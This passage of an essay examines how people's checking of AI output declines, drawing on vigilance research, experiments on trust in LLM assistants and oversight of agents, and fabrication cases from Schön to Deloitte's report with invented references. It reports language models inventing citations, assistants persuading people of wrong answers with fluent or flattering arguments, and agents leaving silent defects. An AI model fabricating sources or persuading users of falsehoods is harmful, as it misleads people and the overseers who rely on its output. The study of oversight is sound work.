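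People get worse at spotting something when it is rare because they tend to give up the search sooner and may also answer too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer and found that they corrected many of their misses. But haste cannot be the only cause, because making people wait before answering has not eliminated the effect, according to the review of remedies in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026). Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at didn't help either. Inserting extra known targets did help, as long as they resembled the real ones.

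More recent evidence again suggests that attention matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues doubt that it accounts for the whole effect. People reported their own lapses, and the questions may have kept them more alert than usual. Still, the result suggests that someone with no other task can be distracted by her own thoughts, much as a busy pilot is distracted by the controls.

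Rarity also affects detection of each kind of target separately. In the smartphone game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, report a logarithmic relationship across millions of searches, so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points. Some of this could be because players have had little practice at recognising items they have hardly ever seen. Similarly, if the analyst often corrects misspelt names and wrong years, she is practised at finding those but may still overlook the first wholly invented reference.

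People can miss a larger share of targets but fewer targets in total when targets are rarer. With the 2005 figures, if 50% of 1,000 displays contain a target, people miss 35 of the 500 targets. If 1% do, they miss three of the ten. The rare-target effect therefore removes some of the benefit of a better system, but in this case most of it remains. As fabrications become rarer, a check also loses value faster than a checking rule with a fixed detection rate would suggest, because the chance of catching a fabrication falls along with the chance that there is one.

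### When looking less often is correct

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object to the term "complacency". They wrote in 2000, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person monitoring several instruments can look at only one at a time, and she should look less often at those that rarely need attention. However well she divides her time, some faults will occur while she is looking elsewhere.

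Moray and Inagaki conclude that, to identify complacency, researchers need to measure how often people check a system and compare it with how often they ought to. Only someone who checks less often than they ought to is complacent. Suppose a pilot's other tasks leave her time to glance at a gauge only every 20 seconds. If a fault shows for just ten seconds, as in the simulator, she will miss half of the faults even though she is checking as often as she should. A researcher who counted only her misses would think she was complacent.

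This is a good argument against treating every miss as evidence of a lapse, but it does not explain the main simulator result very well. In the 1992 experiment, the alternating group faced about as many failures overall as the constant group and caught many more of them, yet the groups did not differ significantly on the other tasks. If people could catch more failures without steering noticeably worse, those who caught fewer were probably not dividing their attention as well as they could. With only 24 people, though, a small difference in performance on the other tasks might have gone undetected.

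*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the comparison that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It assigns a penalty to each way people divided their attention in a simulation of this kind and calculates which pattern has the lowest. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. People using automation of constant, high reliability monitored inefficiently by this standard, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

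The model's best pattern may not apply outside that simulation. When each check takes effort, the checking rule is to check less often as faults become rarer, and an analyst who does so for that reason is not complacent. She could be complacent if she checks less because nothing has gone wrong lately, without knowing how often the system invents references. Counting her lookups would not show which reason she had.

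### From gauges to references

People did so well in the simulator when monitoring was their only task because anyone who looks at a drifting pointer can see that something is wrong. That visibility is also the main reason not to apply the result directly to AI text. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as a signal-detection task in which a person has to distinguish real problems from harmless variation. It notes that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden or scattered across systems. The cue that would expose the tenth reference is in a library catalogue, so relieving the analyst of her other duties would help only if she used the time to check it.

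Text also has an advantage over gauges because it stays on the page. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes older research on watch-keeping, which used signals that soon vanished, from medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. A reference does not disappear while the analyst is looking at the cost estimates, so her situation is closer to the radiologists' than to the simulator pilots'.

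The rare-target effect probably matters more for a fabricated reference that almost matches a real paper, like the part-real fakes in Ansari's collection, than for one that appears in no catalogue. An analyst who has looked up 400 references and found them all genuine may well dismiss a wrong co-author as a typing error, and so miss the fabrication even though she checked the reference. No experiment described here has tested this on references, so the size of the effect is unknown.

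The simulator results apply more directly to the automatic reference checker. Like the routine that monitored the gauges, it reports faults but sometimes misses one. People in the simulator became complacent when they had other tasks competing for their attention, as an analyst using the checker on a deadline does. She also has to open another source to find what the checker missed.

Researchers have begun to test how well people monitor text and code produced by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how people review an agent's work. People missed small but important errors when they read a long record of the agent's steps. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made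 them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Users' growing confidence in their own checking therefore appears to be a poor guide to whether it works.

People who keep using an automated system after a visible failure seem to forgive it quickly, so the failure may not keep them vigilant for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, trust fell after the automation failed and was already recovering ten seconds after the end of a second failure. Other people stop using the system. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes often abandoned it.

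*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar pattern in how well people checked. Participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, one that caused no visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper treats the pattern as suggestive. Participants who missed a silent defect were often highly confident, and seeing the outcomes of the previous round did not correct their confidence. If the pattern holds for references, catching one fake would make the analyst more careful with the next briefing, but a single good briefing might undo the effect.

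## Whether users of language models check less as trust grows

In eight months, nobody has told the analyst which of her system's references were real. Researchers call such information ground-truth feedback, meaning evidence from something other than the source about whether an output was correct. People who bet on a forecast get it as soon as the result comes in, while people who cite a paper they have never opened may not get it for years, if ever. In the experiments that most directly vary a language model's record, whether the record had any effect depended on whether people received this feedback.

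### Five conversations with one assistant

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments and registered their predictions in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size. They got about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

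The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one was right half the time. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people ended up with the assistant's answer.

| Experiment | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
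|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always tried to talk students out of a correct answer they were very sure of. Students who had received feedback gave in to the helpful assistant far more often than to the unhelpful one. Students without feedback gave in slightly more often to the unhelpful assistant, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

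So when people weren't told the answers, an assistant that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. The analyst has had no such feedback since she stopped looking up references. Her system could have invented one reference in ten during that time, or none, and she might trust it equally either way.

### Whether trust accumulates

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues mostly trusted the AI assistant from the start, although the researchers had expected them to begin cautiously and relax as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer, before it had any record. After four conversations in which a helpful AI had been right, 90% did, an increase that could be due to chance. With the mixed AI, only 55% did so in the fifth conversation. The researchers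 conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained.

If so, asking whether the analyst checks less as her trust grows may be slightly misplaced. She may have been ready to accept an invented reference in her first week. Her eight good months would then matter mainly because nothing in them made her more careful.

However, the researchers point out a flaw in the comparison between the first and fifth conversations. The assistant was arguing for the right answer in about 80% of the first conversations they counted, but in only about half of the fifth ones. Right answers were easier to argue for, which inflated the starting figure. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of right and wrong answers, a good record raised the assistant's success from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). They had not planned this analysis, and another version of it gave a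 weaker result (p = 0.10).

The third experiment also suggests that a good record can build trust if somebody confirms it. The helpful assistant persuaded 67% of the students who knew it had been right, but only 38% of those who didn't know. With about 50 students in each group, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. These students were almost certain of their own answers, which gave them a reason to resist, but they resisted less when they knew the assistant's record. In the first two experiments, people were unsure of their answers, and at least 90% followed the helpful assistant whether or not they knew its record.

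A confirmed record might therefore make the analyst more willing to accept a conclusion about job training that she would otherwise dispute. But she resembles the unsure participants when she judges whether the tenth paper exists, and they did not need a confirmed record to go along with the assistant.

### A direct test of the persuasion theory

The persuasion research predicts that distrust makes people examine arguments more closely. If that applies to language models, people should be better at telling true claims from false ones when an assistant has a poor record. Jones and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, where the assistant argued for the truth in about half of the fifth conversations.

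The difference between the helpful and mixed assistants is in the direction the theory predicts, but each group had only about 40 people and the statistical tests did not show a reliable difference. The helpful assistant persuaded 96% of people when it was wrong and, judging from the published totals, about 94% when it was right. The mixed assistant persuaded 71% when it was wrong and about 87% when it was right, a gap of about 16 points that was absent for the helpful assistant.

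The results for the unhelpful assistant contradicted the prediction. Measured by how far people's confidence moved, being right gave it less of an advantage than it gave the helpful assistant (p = 0.04) or the mixed one (p = 0.02). Perhaps people stop weighing the arguments of a source they have dismissed, and think hardest about one that could be right or wrong. The experiment that varied a speaker's honesty and expertise together found a similar pattern. The researchers advise caution because being right gave the assistants no advantage overall.

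One result does agree well with the older research. Across the first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not.

### Noticing errors without blaming the source

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, where people without feedback were fairly confident of their own answers, the assistant changed the minds of 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Many of them therefore rejected at least some false arguments. But by the fifth conversation, the group was no more resistant than people whose assistant had always been right.

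The researchers suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Similarly, when the analyst corrects a wrong date in a briefing, she may treat it as a single mistake and keep trusting the references.

Participants' ratings of the assistants also didn't match how often they followed them. In the second experiment, participants without feedback thought the unhelpful assistant had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4 versus 3 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. In the first, participants who received feedback followed the unhelpful assistant 61% of the time, but afterward rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Employers who ask staff whether they trust a system may therefore learn little about how staff treat its output.

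Accurate feedback on an AI's answer can still leave a fabrication undiscovered. When the AI argued for the correct answer in the fourth experiment, about 5% of its conversations still contained a false statement. Nearly half of these conversations concerned the billiard ball. The AI kept saying that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on an Earth shrunk to that size, rather than around 0.04 mm. Participants then learned that the AI's answer was right, which added to its good record without revealing the false figure.

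Feedback has to be about the thing that might be fabricated. If the job-training programme succeeds, the analyst will learn that the briefing's recommendation was good, but not whether the tenth reference is real. The success could make her more confident in a system that had been inventing references all along.

### Fluency as a stand-in for reputation

Students must have trusted the assistants so much in the first conversation for some reason other than the record. Persuasive explanations seem to have been a large part of it. Some students in the third experiment saw only a message that began "The LLM Assistant says" and gave an answer without reasons. In the fifth round, 17% of them adopted that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers described the bare message as a hint from "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation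 partner only as "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made some students trust the message less.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human advisers, who were other participants. Both had been told which answer to defend. In the first conversation, the humans persuaded 50% of the people who disagreed with them, while the AI persuaded 83%. The AI's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics much more often. Even when defending the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

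A good record hardly helped the human advisers. In the fifth conversation, they persuaded 51% of people if they had always argued for the right answer and 45% if they had done so half the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that weak explanations may have offset the trust the humans earned by being right. If so, people trust a source for its record only when it also sounds knowledgeable.

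People might instead have deferred to the AI because they recognised it as one. The researchers described every adviser neutrally, but 94% of those who spoke to the AI guessed what it was. About half of those who spoke to a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI, and 51% of them were persuaded, against 47% of those who guessed that the adviser was human. Explanations that sounded competent appear to have mattered more than the belief that an AI had written them.

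A fluent answer can therefore lead people to trust a system before it has a reputation, which makes it hard to study the effect of the system's record alone. Flattery was also associated with success, although the researchers did not assign it at random. The analyst's tenth reference comes with no explanation, but it may seem more credible because the briefing is well written and the other nine references are real papers.

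These findings are about persuasion. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, excluded anyone who admitted doing so, and offered no reward for accuracy. Some of the people who believed the unhelpful assistant might have looked up its answers if allowed, and the experiments cannot show whether a good record would have stopped them from checking. The models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, are also older than today's, which are more often right and may be more convincing when wrong.

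### Trust and wrong advice over thirty decisions

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked trust over 30 decisions, which gave it more time to rise and fall than five conversations would. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and could then change their own answer. They learned the correct answer every time and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

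When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when trust was lower. But when trust was low, they also rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. The public showed the same tendencies on the science questions.

The AI was a simulation that gave the right answer about 71% of the time in the doctors' task. Each answer's accuracy was independent of the one before, so a run of correct answers was little help in predicting the next one. The doctors who trusted it most were not using a better system than those who trusted it least, so their extra trust was a response to luck or to something in themselves.

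Trust was not assigned experimentally, however, so its link with deferring to the AI may have another cause. For example, a doctor who felt unsure of her own diagnoses might both trust the AI more and defer to it more. The correlations between trust and switching to the AI's answer look very strong, from 0.80 to 0.95, but they compare averages at each level of trust, and individual decisions varied much more.

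When the doctors trusted the AI, they accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. This could mean that they were readier to believe it but scrutinised it just as closely. However, a further test with the science questions suggests that trust can also reduce scrutiny. The researchers made some people wait ten seconds before finalising an answer whenever their trust was above 8. These people followed wrong advice less often even though the pause gave them no new information, so at least some of them had apparently been deciding too quickly.

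Giving everyone feedback after every decision did not prevent over-reliance here. They could learn from it how often the AI was right, but not which of its next answers would be wrong. To judge that, the doctors had only their own knowledge and the AI's stated confidence, whereas the analyst could use a catalogue.

### Who looks up the answer

Yazan and colleagues let people look things up and recorded which pages they opened, so their experiment comes closer to measuring verification. They also asked participants how much they trusted chatbots for finding information. Participants with more trust were less likely to open ordinary web pages or consult another AI tool. They were more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions, which does not count as verification, and they agreed more often with its wrong answers.

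The finding fits the idea that trust reduces verification, but the researchers measured trust after the task. Checking could therefore have lowered trust, since anyone who looked up an answer and found the chatbot wrong had a good reason to report less of it. Frequent chatbot users also reported more trust. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." Use may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more.

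By a rough calculation from the published model, trust also explains only about a fifth of the variation in people's tendency to open ordinary web pages. Each person's habit mattered most, and the particular question made almost no difference. Two analysts in the same office could use the same system and get the same eight months of good results, yet one might look up every reference and the other none.

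People were also no more likely to check an answer by opening a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but the same suspicion led them to reject right answers along with wrong ones, and on balance it slightly lowered their accuracy.

Participants who understood more AI terms did not check detectably more often, but they were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that this knowledge helped participants judge what they found, a benefit that counting page visits would not have shown.

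### Fatigue as a rival explanation

Checking takes effort, and people get tired. If they check an AI system's output less towards the end of an afternoon, the reason may be fatigue rather than growing trust.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that users checked a language model's output less as their trust in it grew. Thirteen volunteers at an industrial research laboratory corrected plans that the model had written for a team of AI agents. Each worked through eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born, in a session lasting 70 to 171 minutes. Early on, the volunteers recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but later they often accepted plausible output without rechecking everything it depended on.

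The researchers describe this as a paradox in which trust rose while verification declined. The evidence that trust rose is weak because the volunteers answered two different questions. Beforehand, they gave an average of 3.62 out of 7 when asked whether they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they gave 5.54 when asked whether they trusted the tool to merge or split steps in a plan appropriately. Someone can doubt a chatbot's facts and still trust it to merge two steps.

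The decline in checking is more believable, but He and colleagues give no counts of it. They attribute it to fatigue and rushing to finish. The volunteers also took more care when a change seemed risky. One avoided asking the model to rewrite a whole plan, comparing it to "rolling a dice". They seem to have saved their effort for the changes they thought most likely to go wrong, which fits the rule for when to check if they judged the risks correctly.

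In a shorter study, by contrast, Yazan and colleagues found that participants were about as likely to open outside pages for the last question as for the first. Participants took about 20 minutes on average and asked the chatbot fewer questions as they went on, probably because they were tiring. Fatigue may take longer than 20 minutes to affect verification, or it may affect chatting first because people find chatting less useful than checking.

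Researchers could test whether fatigue or trust reduces checking by changing the system or letting people rest. If an analyst checks less because she is tired, she should check more after a night's sleep, but not after switching to an unfamiliar system late in the day. If she checks less because she trusts the old system, the switch should make her check more, but sleep should not. Volunteers in the planning study changed tools halfway through, but the two versions looked much alike, so the change was a poor test.

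An employer can deal with fatigue by scheduling important checks for the morning or dividing them among several people. These measures would do little for an analyst who is alert but sees no reason to check.

### Questions people ask in real conversations

Biswas and Lin analysed conversations from ordinary chatbot use, where, unlike in the laboratory, there is no set of questions with known answers. The conversations show only what users typed. They contain 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user visibly scrutinised the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing it. In the rest, the user went on without objecting.

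This figure is a poor estimate of how often people verify what chatbots tell them. If the analyst found a reference in a library catalogue and then typed her next request, the researchers would count her reply as acceptance. They would count "Are you sure?" as scrutiny, even though the answer would come from the same chatbot. The true rate of verification could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

A language model sorted the replies. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "scrutiny" labels, but nobody measured how many cases of scrutiny the model missed. The users had chosen to share their conversations publicly or to take part in research, so they may not be typical.

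The variation between conversations is more informative. In the most scrutinized tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in this group as those that began with a writing task (14.0% against 5.2%). It may help to explain the difference that users can see within seconds when code fails to run but get no such feedback on an essay, although people also want different things from the two.

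Users were about 25 percentage points more likely to scrutinise an answer if they had scrutinised the previous one. Nearly all of this difference arose because some conversations contained much more scrutiny than others. Within conversations of at least five relevant replies, users were about as likely to question an answer whether or not they had questioned the one before. This is some evidence against the idea that catching a chatbot's mistake once makes users more careful, but a sceptical reply does not always mean that the user has found a mistake.

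Users were somewhat more likely to scrutinize answers that appealed to research or experts, or that included web addresses. Appearing well sourced evidently does not stop everyone from questioning an answer. But chatbots probably mention sources most when the facts matter, which is when people have more reason to ask questions.

The analysis treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether the same person asks fewer questions in her hundredth conversation than in her first. It also doesn't measure trust, which would be hard to infer from people's behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of doing this using people's interactions with the AI, but none accurately identified when trust was high or low.

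### Following the same people for six months

None of these studies combined varying the track record of a system that people used for months, planting fabrications in its output, and logging what those people looked up. A study that did all three could follow analysts who receive a weekly briefing with ten references from a named AI system.

The researchers would need to vary how often the model invents references separately from whether analysts are told about it. They could give some analysts a version that invents one reference in 20 and others a version that invents one in 500. Within each group, half would get a monthly report from a librarian on which references were real. If a model's record affects checking only when somebody confirms it, the amount of checking should differ between the two versions only among analysts who get the report. If familiarity alone makes people careless,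 checking should also decline among analysts who don't get the report, even with the version that often invents references.

Near the end of the study, the researchers would plant the same invented reference in every analyst's briefing, then remove it before the briefing reached anyone who might act on it. An analyst who caught one fake might be more careful with the next, so only the first would give a reliable result. The study would need about 290 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 30% and 20%.

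Lookups would be much easier to study than misses, because each analyst would have about 260 references to check or ignore over the six months. The researchers should compare each analyst's later checking with her own in the first weeks, since people differ so much in their habits. They should also report separately on analysts who looked up nothing in those weeks, because their checking cannot fall and including them with the others would hide a decline.

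## Fakes that passed because of who produced them

Nobody has yet followed analysts for six months in this way, but investigators have reconstructed several cases in which fabrications got past people whose job was to catch them. Their reports describe what the checkers thought of the producer, what they could have looked up, and what they did when somebody warned them. Three of the producers were people, and the others were an accounting system and the language models used in some recent consultancy reports, court filings and scientific papers.

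### A physicist whose experiments nobody watched

Jan Hendrik Schön worked at Bell Labs, the American industrial laboratory whose scientists invented the transistor. Around 2000, he reported a series of new electronic devices and superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. After other physicists questioned his data, the laboratory's managers appointed a committee. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had used the same data to represent different materials and presented curves generated from mathematical formulas as measurements. In one figure, supposedly showing superconductivity in a polymer, identical curves appeared several times.

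His standing came mostly from the results themselves. The committee wrote that, if real, they would have amounted to a remarkable number of major breakthroughs.

His coauthors could have watched an experiment or asked for the raw data. None of them witnessed any of his most significant results, and by the time the committee asked for the data, he had deleted nearly all of it, reportedly because his old computer was short of memory. No working device survived either. Comparing the graphs in his published papers was a much easier check. Physicists elsewhere began to notice reused graphs in April and May 2002, according to a reference article from EBSCO, and the committee was at work by the end of May.

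Schön's coauthors never watched him work, but his reputation probably wasn't the reason. The committee found nothing unusual about the coauthors' laboratory practices, and said that scientists had no clear standard for how far coauthors should verify each other's results.

Reputation may explain more of what happened after the first warnings, but the evidence that it protected him is weak. Managers heard about problems with his work in the autumn of 2001 but put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct* (2002). They appointed the committee about half a year later. Sloppiness is far more common than fraud, though, so they might have made the same guess about anyone.

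### The fastest chemist in the laboratory

Annie Dookhan tested suspected drugs for criminal trials at a state laboratory in Boston. In August 2012, she admitted to "dry-labbing" (reporting results without doing all the required tests) and to tampering with samples to turn negative results into positive ones. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory* (2014) compares her output with that of the next most productive chemist.

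| Period | Samples Dookhan reported | Next most productive chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | About 3,640 |
| 2005 | 8,777 | About 3,640 |
| First half of 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

A Supreme Court ruling in June 2009 made chemists spend much more time testifying, and everyone's output fell. Dookhan's soon recovered, although she spent more than 200 hours in court in 2010.

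These numbers concerned Charles Salemi, who supervised the laboratory, but he decided that she was eager to please and rushing. Several chemists, who knew how long a test took, suspected from the same numbers that she was not doing the tests.

Retesting her samples would have been an imperfect check, because it shows whether a result is right, not whether anyone ran the test. Most packets that police send to a drug laboratory presumably do contain drugs, so a chemist who guessed would often be right. In the spring of 2011, Michael Lawler, a senior chemist, began secretly monitoring her chemicals and discarded microscope slides to see whether she was doing one of the slower tests. This took almost no effort, but when he brought his suspicions to his union, an official warned him that he could damage a young woman's career, and he kept quiet.

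The laboratory also had some feedback on whether its chemists' results were correct. A second chemist normally confirmed each result on a more reliable instrument, and from 2010 one of these confirming chemists noticed that Dookhan's samples came back more often than average because the two results disagreed. Managers still thought more highly of her than of her colleagues, although her track record was worse by this measure.

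In January 2010, Salemi and a colleague audited a month of her paperwork but did not look at the underlying test data. They found only incomplete forms. One sample in the audit had twice failed to show cocaine on the confirming instrument before a third run showed a strong positive.

In June 2011, an evidence officer entering results into a computer noticed that something was wrong with the records, and the officer's supervisor found that Dookhan had taken 90 samples that nobody had signed out to her. Dookhan's managers still let her finish testing the samples she had, and she testified in court 32 more times. The rest of what she had done came out a year later, when the state police took over the laboratory and two employees reported her.

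Those employees said the health department, which ran the laboratory, ignored the problems because it was "enamored" with her productivity. After the missing signatures came to light, the director responsible for the laboratory quietly moved her to other duties, on the grounds that she had always been an outstanding employee. This is fairly strong evidence that her reputation softened her managers' response to warnings.

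The Dookhan case is weaker evidence that her reputation caused the poor checking in the first place. The Inspector General's office found that the directors were ill-suited to running a forensic laboratory and provided almost no supervision, and that quality control focused on the equipment. The superficial audit wasn't special treatment either, because Salemi and his colleague also audited two other chemists, so that Dookhan would not feel targeted. The managers' admiration for Dookhan is also hard to separate from their need for her output, since managers with a heavy caseload have a reason not to investigate their fastest worker, even if they have doubts about her. Later, the directors may also have kept quiet to protect a federal grant.

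### A star reporter and the colleague who doubted him

In November 2018, the freelance reporter Juan Moreno told an editor at *Der Spiegel*, a leading German news magazine, that his co-author, Claas Relotius, had invented parts of their article about migrants and an armed militia on the US–Mexican border. Relotius had won about 40 journalism prizes. He had written or contributed to about 60 articles for the magazine and its website, and had partly or largely invented a number of them.

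Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of a three-person commission, describes the trust Relotius's superiors had in him as "absolute". One colleague reportedly called him the talent of the century. When the commission asked experienced reporters whether they had wondered how someone so young kept finding such extraordinary stories, most said they had assumed he was lucky or better than they were.

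The magazine had about 50 fact-checkers, most of whom specialised in a subject. Relotius's desk, which wrote long narrative features, had its own checker, who handled stories on any topic from anywhere. He rarely asked the specialists for help, and other checkers noticed that the manuscripts he checked came back with unusually few corrections. The rules required less checking of scenes and places in features than of facts in news reports. When Moreno sent him these doubts, the checker replied that he did only the normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

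Some of the checks would have been easy. In 2015, a reader found errors in a Relotius article with a simple Google search and emailed the editors, but nobody replied. In 2018, the editors could have contacted the militiaman Moreno had identified through his Instagram profile, or telephoned the photographer who had taken his picture. Instead, they passed Moreno's evidence to Relotius and asked him to respond, which gave him the chance to invent more. Two weeks after Moreno's first call, the magazine published a cover story with passages that Relotius claimed to have reported from the Pacific island of Kiribati, where he had never been.

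Moreno drove about 700 kilometres to Arizona with a photographer, at his own expense, and filmed a leader of the militia saying he did not know Relotius. Relotius answered with an email he had doctored, and the editor handling the case thought it cast doubt on the videos. Relotius confessed on 13 December, after a colleague confronted him and the magazine found the original email in his account.

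The Relotius case is the best evidence that reputation protects a fabricator, because several people explained why they believed him. One reader suspected that an article was invented and sent Relotius a marked-up copy. She dropped her suspicions after his friendly reply, partly because he seemed credible and partly because he wrote for *Der Spiegel*. Relotius's department head told Moreno that he had no reason for now to doubt Relotius's integrity. The commission concluded that the editors had trusted Relotius and distrusted Moreno.

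The contrast between the two reporters is informative because the same editors judged both men's work on the same article. But Moreno had already argued with the department head about sharing the story and admitted that vanity was one of his motives, so the editors had a reason besides his lower standing to dismiss what he said.

A fake by a less celebrated writer could also pass. The commission found one other deliberate fabricator, an outside author who had written 43 pieces for the magazine and its website. He had seriously falsified two of them, including one that appeared in the magazine in August 2018.

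People also trusted the fact-checking department. In 2017, a television team from the same company discovered that an Iraqi boy's story differed from Relotius's account, but did not pursue the discrepancy, partly because they assumed the fact-checkers had verified the article. The department's reputation discouraged others from checking, even though its own process relied heavily on believing the author.

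### An accounting system that courts presumed to be correct

In Britain, subpostmasters run local post offices and are responsible for the cash in them. From the late 1990s, the Post Office had them use an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. There had been only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after the system came into use.

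Average convictions therefore rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The increase could have prompted someone to ask whether the system was wrong, but anyone who already trusted it could have concluded that it was exposing thefts the Post Office used to miss.

The UK Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a presumption in English law that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In effect, this presumption treated every computer as a reputable source, whatever its track record. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the current principles to a 1999 act of Parliament.

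The Expert Witness Institute (EWI, 2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption that the software was working by showing that it may have been faulty. The other side must then prove that it was working. This protection is of little use to someone who sees only the screen in her own branch, because the evidence of faults is likely to be in technical records held elsewhere. Examining those records was the most useful check, but the people with the best access to them wanted to use the software's figures.

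Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, concluded in July 2025 that a number of senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the system could produce illusory losses. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Reputation does not explain well the conduct of employees who knew about the errors and may have had institutional reasons to deny them. It better explains the courts' failure, because the law required courts to presume that the system was reliable, and judges and jurors had little information of their own with which to question it.

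The ministry has asked for views on changing the presumption. It wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely records. Requiring proof that every computer works could slow prosecutions.

### Trusting the model or trusting whoever signed

If the analyst passes the tenth reference to the minister and he accepts it, she has relied on the AI system and he has relied on her, perhaps without knowing that an AI was involved. The same distinction applies to other documents that people write with language models.

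| Document | Relies on the language model | Relies on whoever signed |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The analyst | The minister |
| Consultancy report | The firm's staff | The client |
| Court filing | The lawyer | The lawyer's client, and the judge until somebody looks up the cases |
| Scientific paper | The authors | Reviewers, editors and readers |

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the fee of about A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book supposedly by a law professor whose field he knew. The first version did not disclose that Deloitte had used a language model, so the officials who accepted it were trusting Deloitte, regardless of their views on AI.

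In June 2026, a KPMG report on AI also turned out to contain invented references. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, relays a warning from GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, that such citations are becoming more common. KPMG writes about AI for its clients and presumably has staff who know that language models invent references, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the error.

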